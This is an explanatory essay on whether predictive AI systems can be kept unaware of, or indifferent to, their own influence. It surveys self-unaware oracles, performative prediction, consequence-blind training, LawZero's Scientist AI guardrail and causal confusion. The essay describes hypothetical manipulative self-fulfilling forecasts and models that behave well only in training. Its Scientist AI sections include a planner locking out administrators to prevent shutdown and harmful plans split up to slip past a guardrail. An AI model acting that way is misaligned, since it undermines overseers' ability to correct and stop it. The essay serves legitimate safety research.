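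There is much less evidence of gains beyond these fields. The robot arm worked in new rooms but only on short movements, and the causal practice carried over to medical questions but not to the treatment of patients. Zhu points out that agents in the real world often have neither an accurate simulator nor an easy way to reset and try again. A model learning to set a company's prices from monthly sales would get 12 results a year. At that rate, one company would need more than 60,000 years to collect as many results as the robot recordings contain, and customers, competitors and the economy would change long before then.

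## Can a predictor stay unaware of its own influence?

Text, tools and reinforcement learning can all teach a model what actions do. A model could know this and still not represent its own outputs as actions, like the waterworks program after someone connects its log to the pumps. If developers could keep a predictor unaware that its outputs are actions, it might be safe however much else it knew, because it would never treat its answers as a way of changing anything.

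### The self-unaware oracle

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed such a system in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). An oracle is a system that only answers questions. This one would learn to fill in hidden parts of a huge body of data, perhaps the whole internet, and so build a detailed world model with no concept of "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that supercomputer, but it wouldn't conclude that it was the project.

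Such a system couldn't recognise a question as addressed to it, so ordinary software would have to search its world model for an answer. To find a cancer treatment, the software would look for the least improbable story in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. People would then read the story and try the treatment. The system's data might later include news of its success, but it would model the oracle in those reports as just another part of the world, not as itself. Byrnes suggested asking only for discoveries by people with no access to an oracle, so that the system's guesses about the oracle wouldn't affect its answers.

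Byrnes thought that a system that didn't know it was a physical computation couldn't manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself, but that accidents could still happen. For example, the oracle might describe a cure and leave out the plague that follows, because its model treated the plague as an irrelevant detail. He expected follow-up questions to reveal such omissions, since the answers might be wrong but wouldn't be manipulative.

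In the comments, Byrnes said that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to affect the world deliberately. It needs self-knowledge, such as "I wrote 0 into register X", and knowledge of what follows, such as that programmers will read the register and change what they do. He wanted to withhold the self-knowledge. One commenter considered removing anything the system had influenced from its data, but doubted this would work. The commenter had worked for an advertising company that anonymised its customer data to the legal standard, then found it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people.

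The main objection came from a commenter who agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that "we have no idea how to do this". Byrnes had offered a future descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as an example. The commenter thought that such a model could well become self-aware, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. This is a serious problem for the proposal because developers choose the training method, but training determines what goes into the world model. They can't leave out the concept of a self the way they could leave out a line of code.

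Byrnes dropped the requirement a few weeks later in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and suspected that it would make the world model worse, because it's useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He relied instead on the argument, familiar from the simulator view, that training on fixed data doesn't reward a model for making later data easier to predict. If a model happened to develop such a strategy, further training would be as likely to remove it as to keep it. He also wanted developers to stop all learning before anyone used the model, and to ask it only about worlds without advanced AI.

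On this argument, the oracle is safe because it has no stake in its effects, so it no longer matters whether it knows that it has effects. Byrnes later added a note that he had become less confident in the argument.

### When an answer changes what the model reads next

His doubts came from cases where a model's later inputs depend on its answers. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he imagines asking a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then training it on articles about whatever it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the model might answer "hematite" because the articles it then trains on will be easier to predict.

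Whether this happens depends on how software picks the answer. Suppose the model gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. The likeliest article has a probability of 0.1 after "pyrite" and 0.5 after "hematite". The likeliest complete texts then have these probabilities:

Pyrite and its article: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

Hematite and its article: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

Software that searches for the most likely complete text will answer "hematite". Software that draws one token at a time, as language models usually do, will answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, however confusing the articles are. A commenter on the post made this point and added that training doesn't encourage manipulation. If a model outputs a strange sentence to make later text easier to predict, that sentence is itself a bad prediction, so training makes it less likely.

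Byrnes accepted this for models with consistent probabilities, but he worried that a practical system might take shortcuts. People sometimes reject a claim because it has an implausible consequence, when they should have accepted the consequence. A model that made the same mistake would choose answers partly for their effects, without having that goal.

### Two forecasts that both come true

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Suppose a well-known model publishes the probability of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail. The probability of a run is 5% if the forecast is low, because depositors stay calm, but 95% if the forecast is high, because they panic.

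The model can publish 5% and be right, or publish 95% and be right. The expected log-loss is the same for both:

Publishing 5%: 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.20

Publishing 95%: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20

Accuracy therefore gives the system no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank standing, and a small change to the example would favour the forecast that causes a run. If publishing 99% made a run 99% likely, the expected loss would be 0.06, and a system that chose forecasts to minimise expected loss would publish 99% and cause the run.

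The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term *performative prediction* for cases where making a prediction can change reality, so that the prediction becomes inaccurate or fulfils itself. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on a road can turn out wrong if it leads drivers to avoid that road. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that this effect invalidated any economic forecast published with enough authority. Three other scholars replied that at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

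*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that an algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently, but that they are "not always desirable". The forecasts are calibrated, which means, for instance, that events given a 30% forecast happen about 30% of the time. The 95% forecast for the bank is ruinous even though it is calibrated.

### Why past data can't show whether a model is blind

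*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, 2023) calls an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing that answer, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. A consequence-blind oracle chooses as if its answer could not change the rest of the world, and under that assumption only one answer is right.

Suppose a bank run would have a probability of 10% if nobody published a forecast. A consequence-blind model publishes 10%. Depositors see this as low, which reduces the real probability to 5%, and the model's expected loss is 0.22 instead of the achievable 0.20. The model is slightly less accurate but has no incentive to cause a run, though it can still cause one by accident. If bad news led it to publish 60%, depositors might panic just as they would if a manipulative system had published the same number.

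A consequence-blind oracle may know a lot about itself. Hudson and Treutlein describe one that accurately models the machine it runs on but doesn't connect that machine with the answer it is choosing. They would prefer an oracle unaware of its own existence, but they point out that censoring the data would be hard, because a model might infer that it exists from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

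Developers can't tell a consequence-blind oracle from a consequence-aware one by testing them on historical data. Suppose they train both kinds of model on fifty years of bank records that end before either model existed. The consequence-blind model estimates the chance of a bank run. The consequence-aware model estimates the chance of a run given what it publishes, but its forecasts had no effect on those banks, so it arrives at the same number. The two models have the same loss on every record, however many records there are. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the records also contain no case in which a forecast should have affected the outcome but didn't, so a model can't learn from the data to ignore its influence either. In consequence-invariant training, the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which predictor training selects, but that doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind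 predictor.

The outcome then depends on which kind of model training tends to produce when the data fit both. Hudson and Treutlein offer some reason for optimism. They imagine an event that has an 80% chance if the oracle publishes 80% and a 30% chance if it publishes 30%. An oracle that minimises its expected loss will publish 80%, because the expected loss is 0.50 for that forecast and 0.61 for 30%. An oracle that reports its honest estimate could publish either. Both oracles have to work out the estimate, but the loss-minimising one also has to work out which report would score best. Because this extra calculation never improved its score in training, training may favour the simpler, honest rule.

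But the honest oracle still has to publish one of the two numbers, and nobody knows how it would choose. Hudson and Treutlein think that full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely.

### What a predictor needs before it steers

To cause a bank run on purpose, a model has to represent that people will read its output as a forecast, know how depositors react to forecasts, and choose its output to cause that reaction. It could learn how depositors react from histories of financial panics, but might not learn this from records of its own past forecasts.

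Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain why. They treat publishing a forecast as an intervention. If X stands for the facts about a case, Ŷ for the forecast and Y for the outcome, then the effect of the forecast depends on:

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for a case with features x when someone imposes the forecast ŷ. Suppose a model always gives a high forecast to banks with low reserves and a low forecast to the rest. If runs follow the high forecasts, the records don't show whether the forecasts or the low reserves caused the runs, because no two banks with the same reserves received different forecasts.

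Adding random noise to the forecasts solves the problem, because banks with equal reserves then get different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in some cases the effect can be recovered without noise. For example, if a tiny difference in reserves changes a forecast from "low" to "high", a sudden jump in runs at that point shows the forecast's effect. Language models usually draw their answers at random, so logs of their answers and what happened next may contain the variation needed to learn the answers' effects. A developer who trained a model on such logs could accidentally give it interventional grounding about its own influence.

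A predictor can also come to steer events without knowing that its predictions affect them. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes imagines people who secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices, buy whenever it predicts a rise, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Suppose their buying makes the price rise nine times in ten, while prices otherwise rise half the time. The model's predictions of a rise are then wrong one time in ten, and its predictions of a fall are wrong one time in two. As the model learns from these results, it predicts fewer and fewer falls, until its predictions are mostly causing the rises they predict.

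If a company keeps whichever forecasting models turn out to be right, it may end up with models whose forecasts make themselves come true, even if the models have no knowledge that anyone is watching. A commenter on Byrnes's first post made a similar point about evolution, which has no concept of itself but has produced organisms that protect themselves.

One of Byrnes's remedies is to give the model data on what people did with its predictions, so that it can learn that the price rose because they bought. In this case, the model's ignorance of its own influence contributes to its drift, and information about that influence would help correct it. His other remedies are to stop training the model before anyone looks at its predictions, or to keep people's responses from affecting its later inputs.

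Ordinary training of a base model doesn't cause this drift, because the next word of the passage already exists when the model guesses it. Byrnes calls this kind of guessing *postdiction*. The danger begins when developers train a model on events that happened after people read its forecasts.

By 2021, Byrnes also thought that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He argued that the important question is whether any step in the computation happens because of an effect it is expected to have outside the program. A model could learn to predict its own internal activity without any such steps. He suspected that postdiction doesn't push a model towards them, but he admitted that it doesn't completely rule them out. For example, some people who believe they live in a simulation try to influence whoever runs it, even though they have never seen this work.

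A commenter replied that training might produce a deceptive planner even without rewarding deception, because a planner was the simplest model that fit the data. Byrnes thought that a model that couldn't plan in the real world would be simpler still and predict text equally well. They disagreed about how much complexity planning adds. If a good predictor already needs a world model and a way of searching through strategies, using them to plan in the real world might add very little.

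### Predicting text that other AI systems wrote

A predictor might be unaware of its influence and have no stake in it, yet still produce text that serves someone else's purposes. This is a central worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, although Hubinger and colleagues wrote it largely to argue for predictors. They think that a predictive model, used carefully, is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Prediction is a simple objective, so they expect training to instill it more reliably than a complicated one. Language models also get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, so developers wouldn't have to start again with a weaker kind of system.

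Conditioning means giving the model an observation and having it predict what would most likely accompany that observation. A user who wants safety research might supply the title page of an excellent paper and let the model write the rest. This approach assumes a myopic predictor, but even a perfectly myopic predictor's output depends on who could have written such a paper.

Suppose AI systems write 1% of all texts, and a certain kind of breakthrough appears in one of every 10,000 human texts and one of every 100 AI texts. A million texts will then contain 99 human breakthroughs and 100 AI breakthroughs, so a model asked for a breakthrough should assign a probability of about one half that an AI wrote it. If the user instead asks for something that people achieve a tenth as often and AI systems achieve just as often, the probability rises to 91%. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the change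 with chess. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a great human player, and by 2022 it was a computer.

If the most likely author of a text is an AI system that writes to manipulate its readers, an accurate predictor will write what that system would have written. It might do so without having been given any text by such a system, because it only has to infer that one could exist. The prediction could be dangerous even if the predictor is much less capable than the system it imitates, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence.

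Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only for work that people could plausibly have done, and describing a world in which no powerful AI exists. They also warn against asking for more than the model can deliver, since this makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the output. These precautions limit what users can get from the model. Describing an improbable world can also backfire, because it may lead the model to predict that a deceptive AI produced its input.

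A predictor that assumes nobody will read its own forecast can still make self-fulfilling forecasts if there is another predictor like it. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build such an oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast stays hidden but expects people to read the other's. It therefore predicts what will happen given the other's forecast, and the two can settle on a pair of forecasts that fulfil themselves.

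### Does ignorance last?

A predictor may also work out that it wrote the text it is reading. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When the attribution came at the start instead, the model named someone called Sophia. The model may have recognised the style of its own text, but this is a single example, and OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to mention AI.

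Hubinger and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such recognition. Some things, such as the factors of a large number, are much easier to check than to produce, so a model may become good at detecting machine-written text before it can write text that would pass as human. Once a model assigns a very high probability to the text being its own output, any continuation counts as a correct prediction, so it is very hard to guarantee anything about what it will write.

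Binder and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They trained language models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it answer the same questions about the first model. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it used information about itself that wasn't in the records. This worked only on simple tasks. Because the models were trained to predict themselves, the result shows that language models can acquire some self-knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of how much they acquire from predicting ordinary text.

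A model can also gain self-knowledge without anyone trying to teach it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Evaluation awareness means that a model writes in its reasoning that it may be taking a test. To do this, the model has to represent that someone is examining its outputs, which is close to the first thing it needs before it can steer outcomes. The run used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that a pure predictor would develop the same awareness. The figure may also be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

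Users have their own reasons to tell a predictor about its influence. The consequence-blind bank model published a risk of 10% when the real risk was 5%, and a regulator could correct the error by telling the model that depositors would read its forecast. Doing so would also give the model the fact about itself that Byrnes wanted to withhold.

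## Can a predictor know what actions do and still be safe?

Telling a predictor about its own influence makes it more accurate but gives up one possible source of safety. Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, deliberately does this. Its central component, the Predictor, is meant to learn as much as possible about what actions cause, including the effects of its own answers. Its designers hope to make it safe by giving it no preferences about those effects. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system.

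LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail, which estimates the harm that another AI system's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The Predictor needs to know what actions cause to do this, because otherwise it would approve harmful ones. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors.

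In *The Scientist AI*, an essay for LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals. The design therefore relies on the system having no stake in the results and on limits to what it can do, rather than on ignorance of what actions cause or of its own influence.

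### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalises the proposal, starting with the training data. Before training, a process called epistemic contextualisation rewrites each piece of text as a true statement. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record of which source said it and when.

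In *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the patch is for the servers that run a hospital's appointment system, and the supplier says it closes a security hole. The dataset would record that the supplier said so. Whether the patch closes the hole is a latent variable, an unobserved fact that the Predictor has to infer.

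If 80% of such patches work, and the supplier makes this claim about 95% of the patches that work and 40% of those that don't, then:

P(patch works | supplier's claim) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.90

The supplier's claim raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90. If the supplier made the same claim about every patch, the probability would stay at 0.80.

Contextualisation is also meant to stop the Predictor from picking up the goals of the people who wrote its training text. A base model learns to continue a plea for survival much as the person who wrote it would. The Predictor would instead treat the plea as evidence about the writer and output only the probability that some statement is true.

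### Training towards the posterior

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a prior and updating on the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior, D_n is the dataset of n records, y is the statement in question, and x is its context. The prior covers a vast range of causal models and could favour those with short descriptions. No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network learns an approximation, Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its only target is the posterior, though an honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

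A posterior over causal models can answer questions about interventions, but the causal hierarchy theorem still applies to it. In the two towns with identical records of shorts and ice cream, imposing shorts gives a 0.45 chance of a sale in one and 0.73 in the other. If the prior favours neither town, the posterior will give:

P(ice cream | do(shorts), records) = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.59

This answer is honest but wrong in both towns. To do better, the Predictor needs records of trials or a good reason to favour one explanation.

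Bengio and colleagues therefore require the data to reveal more and more about the true causal structure as the dataset grows, but they don't prove that real data will do this. They suggest using statements generated from sampled causal models to teach the Predictor to handle interventions. Like the invented systems in *CauSim*, these statements could teach it to reason correctly from a causal model without teaching it what patches do to hospital servers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers about the effects of the Predictor's own outputs "remains an open problem".

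### Training that ignores consequences

During training, the Predictor's score depends on how closely its answers match the posterior. Consequence-invariant training rules out any reward, penalty or selection based on what the Predictor's answers would cause, so developers can't use reinforcement learning on outcomes. They also can't train several versions, release them all and keep the one whose forecasts came true, since that might select a version that makes its forecasts come true. If the Predictor's answers affect the world, developers can still record what happened and add it to the dataset for a later training run.

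Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Their definition involves two futures that are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails on a coin that someone will toss after training ends. Swapping the labels of these futures everywhere turns a predictor into a relabelled version of itself, and consequence-invariant training must treat both versions alike. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test, because it would favour one version over the other.

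Bengio and colleagues illustrate a gap in the definition with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. A forecast that the number will rise makes a rise more likely. If a predictor is unchanged when up and down are swapped, it can't steer the number towards 10 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −10. But it could steer the number towards zero, because the swap doesn't change zero. They also say it would be difficult to check from a system's behaviour alone whether its training met the definition.

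### The patch, from query to decision

The Predictor doesn't act. Ordinary software called the scaffold asks it questions and decides what to do with the answers. The scaffold can also call on an AI agent that proposes actions, like the agent with the patch. Suppose the agent wants to install the patch tonight, and the designers have defined the harmful event H as the appointment system going down this week. The scaffold then takes these steps:

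1. It asks the Predictor how likely the patch is to close the security hole. The answer is 0.90.
2. It asks for the probability of H if the agent installs the patch, and again if the agent does nothing.
3. It converts both probabilities of H to log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first.
4. It blocks the patch if the increase is at least a threshold, α. Otherwise it lets the agent go ahead.

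Suppose half of all servers are sturdy and half are fragile, and nobody has told the agent which kind the hospital uses. In any week, 1% of servers go down anyway. The patch doesn't affect sturdy servers but raises the risk for fragile ones to 7%. A component called the Explainer suggests hidden facts that might matter, such as whether the servers are fragile, and the Predictor averages over them:

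Q(H | do(install)) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.04

Q(H | do(nothing)) = 0.01

Increase in log-odds = ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 1.42

If α is 1, the scaffold refuses. Lu and Bengio say it could also ask for more checks or a person's approval. The agent might then propose trying the patch on a copy of the system first, which cuts the risk to 1.5%. The increase is then 0.41, so the scaffold allows the plan.

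The guardrail would have made the wrong decision if it had used P(H | install) in place of P(H | do(install)). Suppose engineers elsewhere knew which of their servers were fragile, and nine out of ten servers they patched were sturdy. In their records, only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 1.6% of patched servers went down. A guardrail that relied on this figure would calculate an increase of 0.48 and approve the original plan. When a predictor is used to veto actions, lacking knowledge of what they cause makes the whole system more dangerous.

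The rule also depends on what the designers count as harm. If attackers are already using the security hole, doing nothing may be worse than installing the patch, but an H that covers only failures caused by maintenance would leave out the harm from those attacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

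Log-odds measure relative risk when probabilities are small, which can give strange results. With α at 1, the scaffold would block an action that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% but allow one that raised it from 50% to 70%. Designers could fix this by adding a limit on the absolute increase, but they can't rely on the Predictor to set a sensible one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that the Predictor can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle but has no preference for following it.

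### The 2026 safety bound

Even if the target is honest, training might produce a Predictor that isn't. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use, compared with never answering. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm from the specific outputs that cause it, so that the guardrail let them through.

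They sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, groups whose training losses are nearly equal. The bound says that at any step t of training:

P(Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000.

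In the proof, the share of dangerous Predictors within each band can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once one grants the assumption about C_bad. The safety case therefore depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are both small, and nobody has measured either.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

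But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that underestimated psychological harm in general could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw. If one in 1,000 Predictors in some loss band had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors follow patterns that many Predictors in a band share. They also require training to include enough questions about harm, so a large general underestimate should raise the loss and move the Predictor into a worse band, although a smaller one might not.

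Their argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariant training. Since nothing in training rewards harm, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if they share some feature that lowers the loss. Researchers could test for this by checking whether anything visible to the training process predicts which Predictors are dangerous among those with the same loss. They could also search a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

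### What the bound doesn't cover

The bound doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, or harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger using the posterior, so it misses hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues also leave out groups of Predictors that influence one another, and attacks that use carefully worded questions or deliberately slanted training data.

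The guardrail also has to work over a long series of decisions. Suppose each of ten actions raises the log-odds of H by 0.4, well below a threshold of 1. If the increases add up, the chance of harm will rise from 1% to 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition that developers would have to check. One possible remedy is to give the system a fixed risk budget and subtract each increase from it.

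The paper also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor. The hospital's patching system is such an agent, so the bound alone wouldn't show that it was safe, even if C_bad and R_shell were tiny.

### Three objections

Training might produce a network that has its own goal and predicts well only because that helps it achieve the goal. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward such a goal, but one could still arise. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network would still have to make coordinated mistakes to cause serious harm, so the bound applies whatever causes the mistakes. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder, and that the Explainer puts its reasoning into sentences that people can check. However, they admit that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in those sentences. This is part of the unsolved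 problem of getting a model to report what it has learned, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

A second objection concerns performative prediction. A bank model that takes account of its own influence can publish either a 5% or a 95% chance of a run and be right. In Scientist AI, the Predictor answers a separate question about each number that the scaffold might publish:

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

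Any q that satisfies this equation is a forecast that would stay accurate after people read it. The scaffold picks one by a written rule. If the rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, for example, the scaffold would publish 5%. This choice steers events, but people can inspect the code that makes it, and the result never feeds back into the Predictor's training. The method works only if the Predictor has learned how depositors react to forecasts.

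The third objection is that nobody has finished the contextualisation process. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but don't provide an algorithm, and the boundary between facts and claims isn't clear even in their examples. They would write "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, yet they also say that scientific theories people have communicated should count as claims. They reply that the process should treat a statement as a claim unless it is a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven result. They also expect the Predictor to become less certain where the data are unclear. That would limit the damage from ordinary errors, but a systematic labelling error could teach the Predictor to treat a false claim as an observation.

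### Experiments so far

Published work on Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. LawZero's research page presents one experimental study, and it tests existing language models, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching off some signals or by adding random noise, then asked the model to identify the sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy.

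This result matters for the first objection because developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. A model with a hidden goal could then behave well only during training. The experiment shows that models can detect the disturbance when asked about it, but using it to deceive anyone would require much more.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an ordinary language model further on contextualised data to see whether it becomes more honest. This would be a useful early test, although they don't plan to build the Predictor from such a model.

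### How to turn the Predictor into a planner

A short program could turn a Predictor with no goals into a planner:

1. Someone gives the program a goal, G.
2. A language model proposes many possible actions.
3. For each action a, the program asks the Predictor for Q(G | do(a), c), where c describes the situation so far.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest score.
5. It adds the result to c and returns to step 2.

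This program is a planner, and V-JEPA 2-AC, the video model that moved a robot arm, uses nearly the same loop. Bengio and colleagues agree that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't one. Fornasiere and colleagues note that software around a language model can easily give it goals.

The planner improves as the Predictor's interventional knowledge improves. Suppose the goal in the first town is to sell an ice cream, and the program can hand out shorts or vouchers. Vouchers raise the chance of a sale to 0.60. A Predictor that confused observation with intervention would score shorts at 0.73, so the program would hand out shorts and make a sale only 45% of the time. If the Predictor knew the effects, it would score shorts at 0.45, and the program would choose vouchers instead. More generally, Richens and Everitt's converse result shows that anyone with the correct causal model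 can work out the best policy for many different goals.

The loop can also produce dangerous plans even when the Predictor's answers are accurate. Suppose the goal is to keep the hospital's appointment system running for a year. Locking out the administrators who could switch it off might get the highest score, because it would make a shutdown less likely. The Predictor doesn't have this goal itself. It only answers the question in step 3, and the program picks the plan with the highest score.

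In LawZero's design, the guardrail would check the action before step 4. Bengio and colleagues give people losing the ability to shut a system down as an example of a harmful event, so a designer could block this plan by including that event in H. An honest Predictor would help, because it would report the plan's risks as accurately as its benefits. People could also read the goal in the program, whereas a goal that arose during reinforcement learning might be hidden in a network's weights.

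But this protection is part of the program, so whoever runs the program can remove it. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, let public users ask only factual questions, and ban questions about what an agent would do. These rules would still allow the question in step 3, which is factual because it asks what would happen if someone took an action. The remaining safeguard is the filter for harmful requests, which might miss a plan split into many harmless-looking questions.

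A search that tries enough plans can also get a harmful one past a guardrail that is nearly always right. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If the language model proposes 1,000 harmful plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be approved. A more accurate Predictor would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also give the program better scores for choosing among the plans that pass.

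## Does a poor grasp of consequences prevent harm?

Lacking knowledge of what actions cause would make the hospital's guardrail more dangerous. In the safety argument, the same ignorance is treated as a protection, on the assumption that a system that plans badly is safe. Whether it is safe depends on which harms require a good plan and how much damage a bad plan does before it fails.

### Causal confusion

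Some AI safety researchers argued in 2022 that causal confusion, by which they meant any mistake about what causes what, is itself a danger. They also introduced the example of shorts and ice cream.

Their argument starts with the claim that a model trained on a fixed dataset learns any correlation that lowers its average error, causal or not. Adding data from other places doesn't fix this. Suppose people in a third town have the same habits as those in the first, but only one day in five is sunny. Someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.73 in the first town and 0.58 in the third. If a model trains on equally many days from each and can't tell which town a record comes from, it will predict 0.68 for both, which is wrong in each. Labeling the records by town would correct both forecasts, but the model would still predict that handing out shorts increases ice cream sales.

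People then use the model to act, and its actions create situations that its training data doesn't cover. For example, few people in the records wear shorts on dull days. Once an agent starts handing out shorts, everyone wears them in the rain, and the model's forecasts fail. The researchers doubted that any dataset could be broad enough to prevent this, since people will want AI systems to do things that nobody has done before. Continual training on the results might help the model correct its forecasts, but a single action could cause a catastrophe first.

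A model with a poor grasp of consequences can fail through incompetence, as the safety argument assumes, but it can also be good at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a care home trains an assistant to keep residents well, and in its records residents who are well rarely complain. If the assistant has learned to aim for few complaints, it may find very effective ways to stop people complaining. It would then have an accurate model of what reduces complaints but a mistaken one of how complaints relate to health.

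The researchers therefore expected causal confusion to hurt alignment, meaning whether a system does what people want, more than capability. They thought it likely to stop a system from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to stop it from understanding them, and least likely to stop it from becoming highly competent. If that order is right, a confused system would still be able to do most of the damage it could otherwise do, but would have a poorer grasp of what people want.

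They had little evidence for the order. Their example was OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew a red stop sign in eight of ten pictures when asked for a green one in a field of red flowers. Stop signs in its training data were probably almost always red. But an image generator from 2022 is a poor guide to today's language models, and the mistake doesn't show whether confusion harms goals more than skills.

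### A sudden gain in competence

The researchers also warned that fine-tuning (further training after a model has learned to predict) could remove the model's confusion, which might suddenly make it much more competent in many situations at once.

The toy shop shows why the change could be abrupt. Because of one wrong number, the planner chose a bet that succeeded about 2% of the time. If someone corrects that number, the planner will choose the bet that succeeds 98% of the time, and every other plan that depends on the number will improve too.

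Such a correction might not take much training. One reader pointed to a finding that retraining only the last layer of a neural network can stop it relying on misleading correlations, which suggests that the network had already learned better features but wasn't using them. A developer could test a model, find that its dangerous plans fail, and then remove the cause of the failure through routine training.

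The researchers didn't claim that this would happen. They thought the most important and most uncertain question in their argument was whether fine-tuning can correct confusion. They also thought that continual training on new data might only replace old misleading correlations with new ones.

### Is this only a problem of capability?

One reader replied that, for people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), causal confusion matters mainly for capability. On this view, any intelligent system will make such mistakes when circumstances change, as people did when they put lead in petrol. A superintelligence's mistakes would be subtler, but a minor danger compared with the other reasons it might kill people.

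One of the researchers accepted much of this. A superintelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused, but the researchers doubted whether training on fixed data could produce one.

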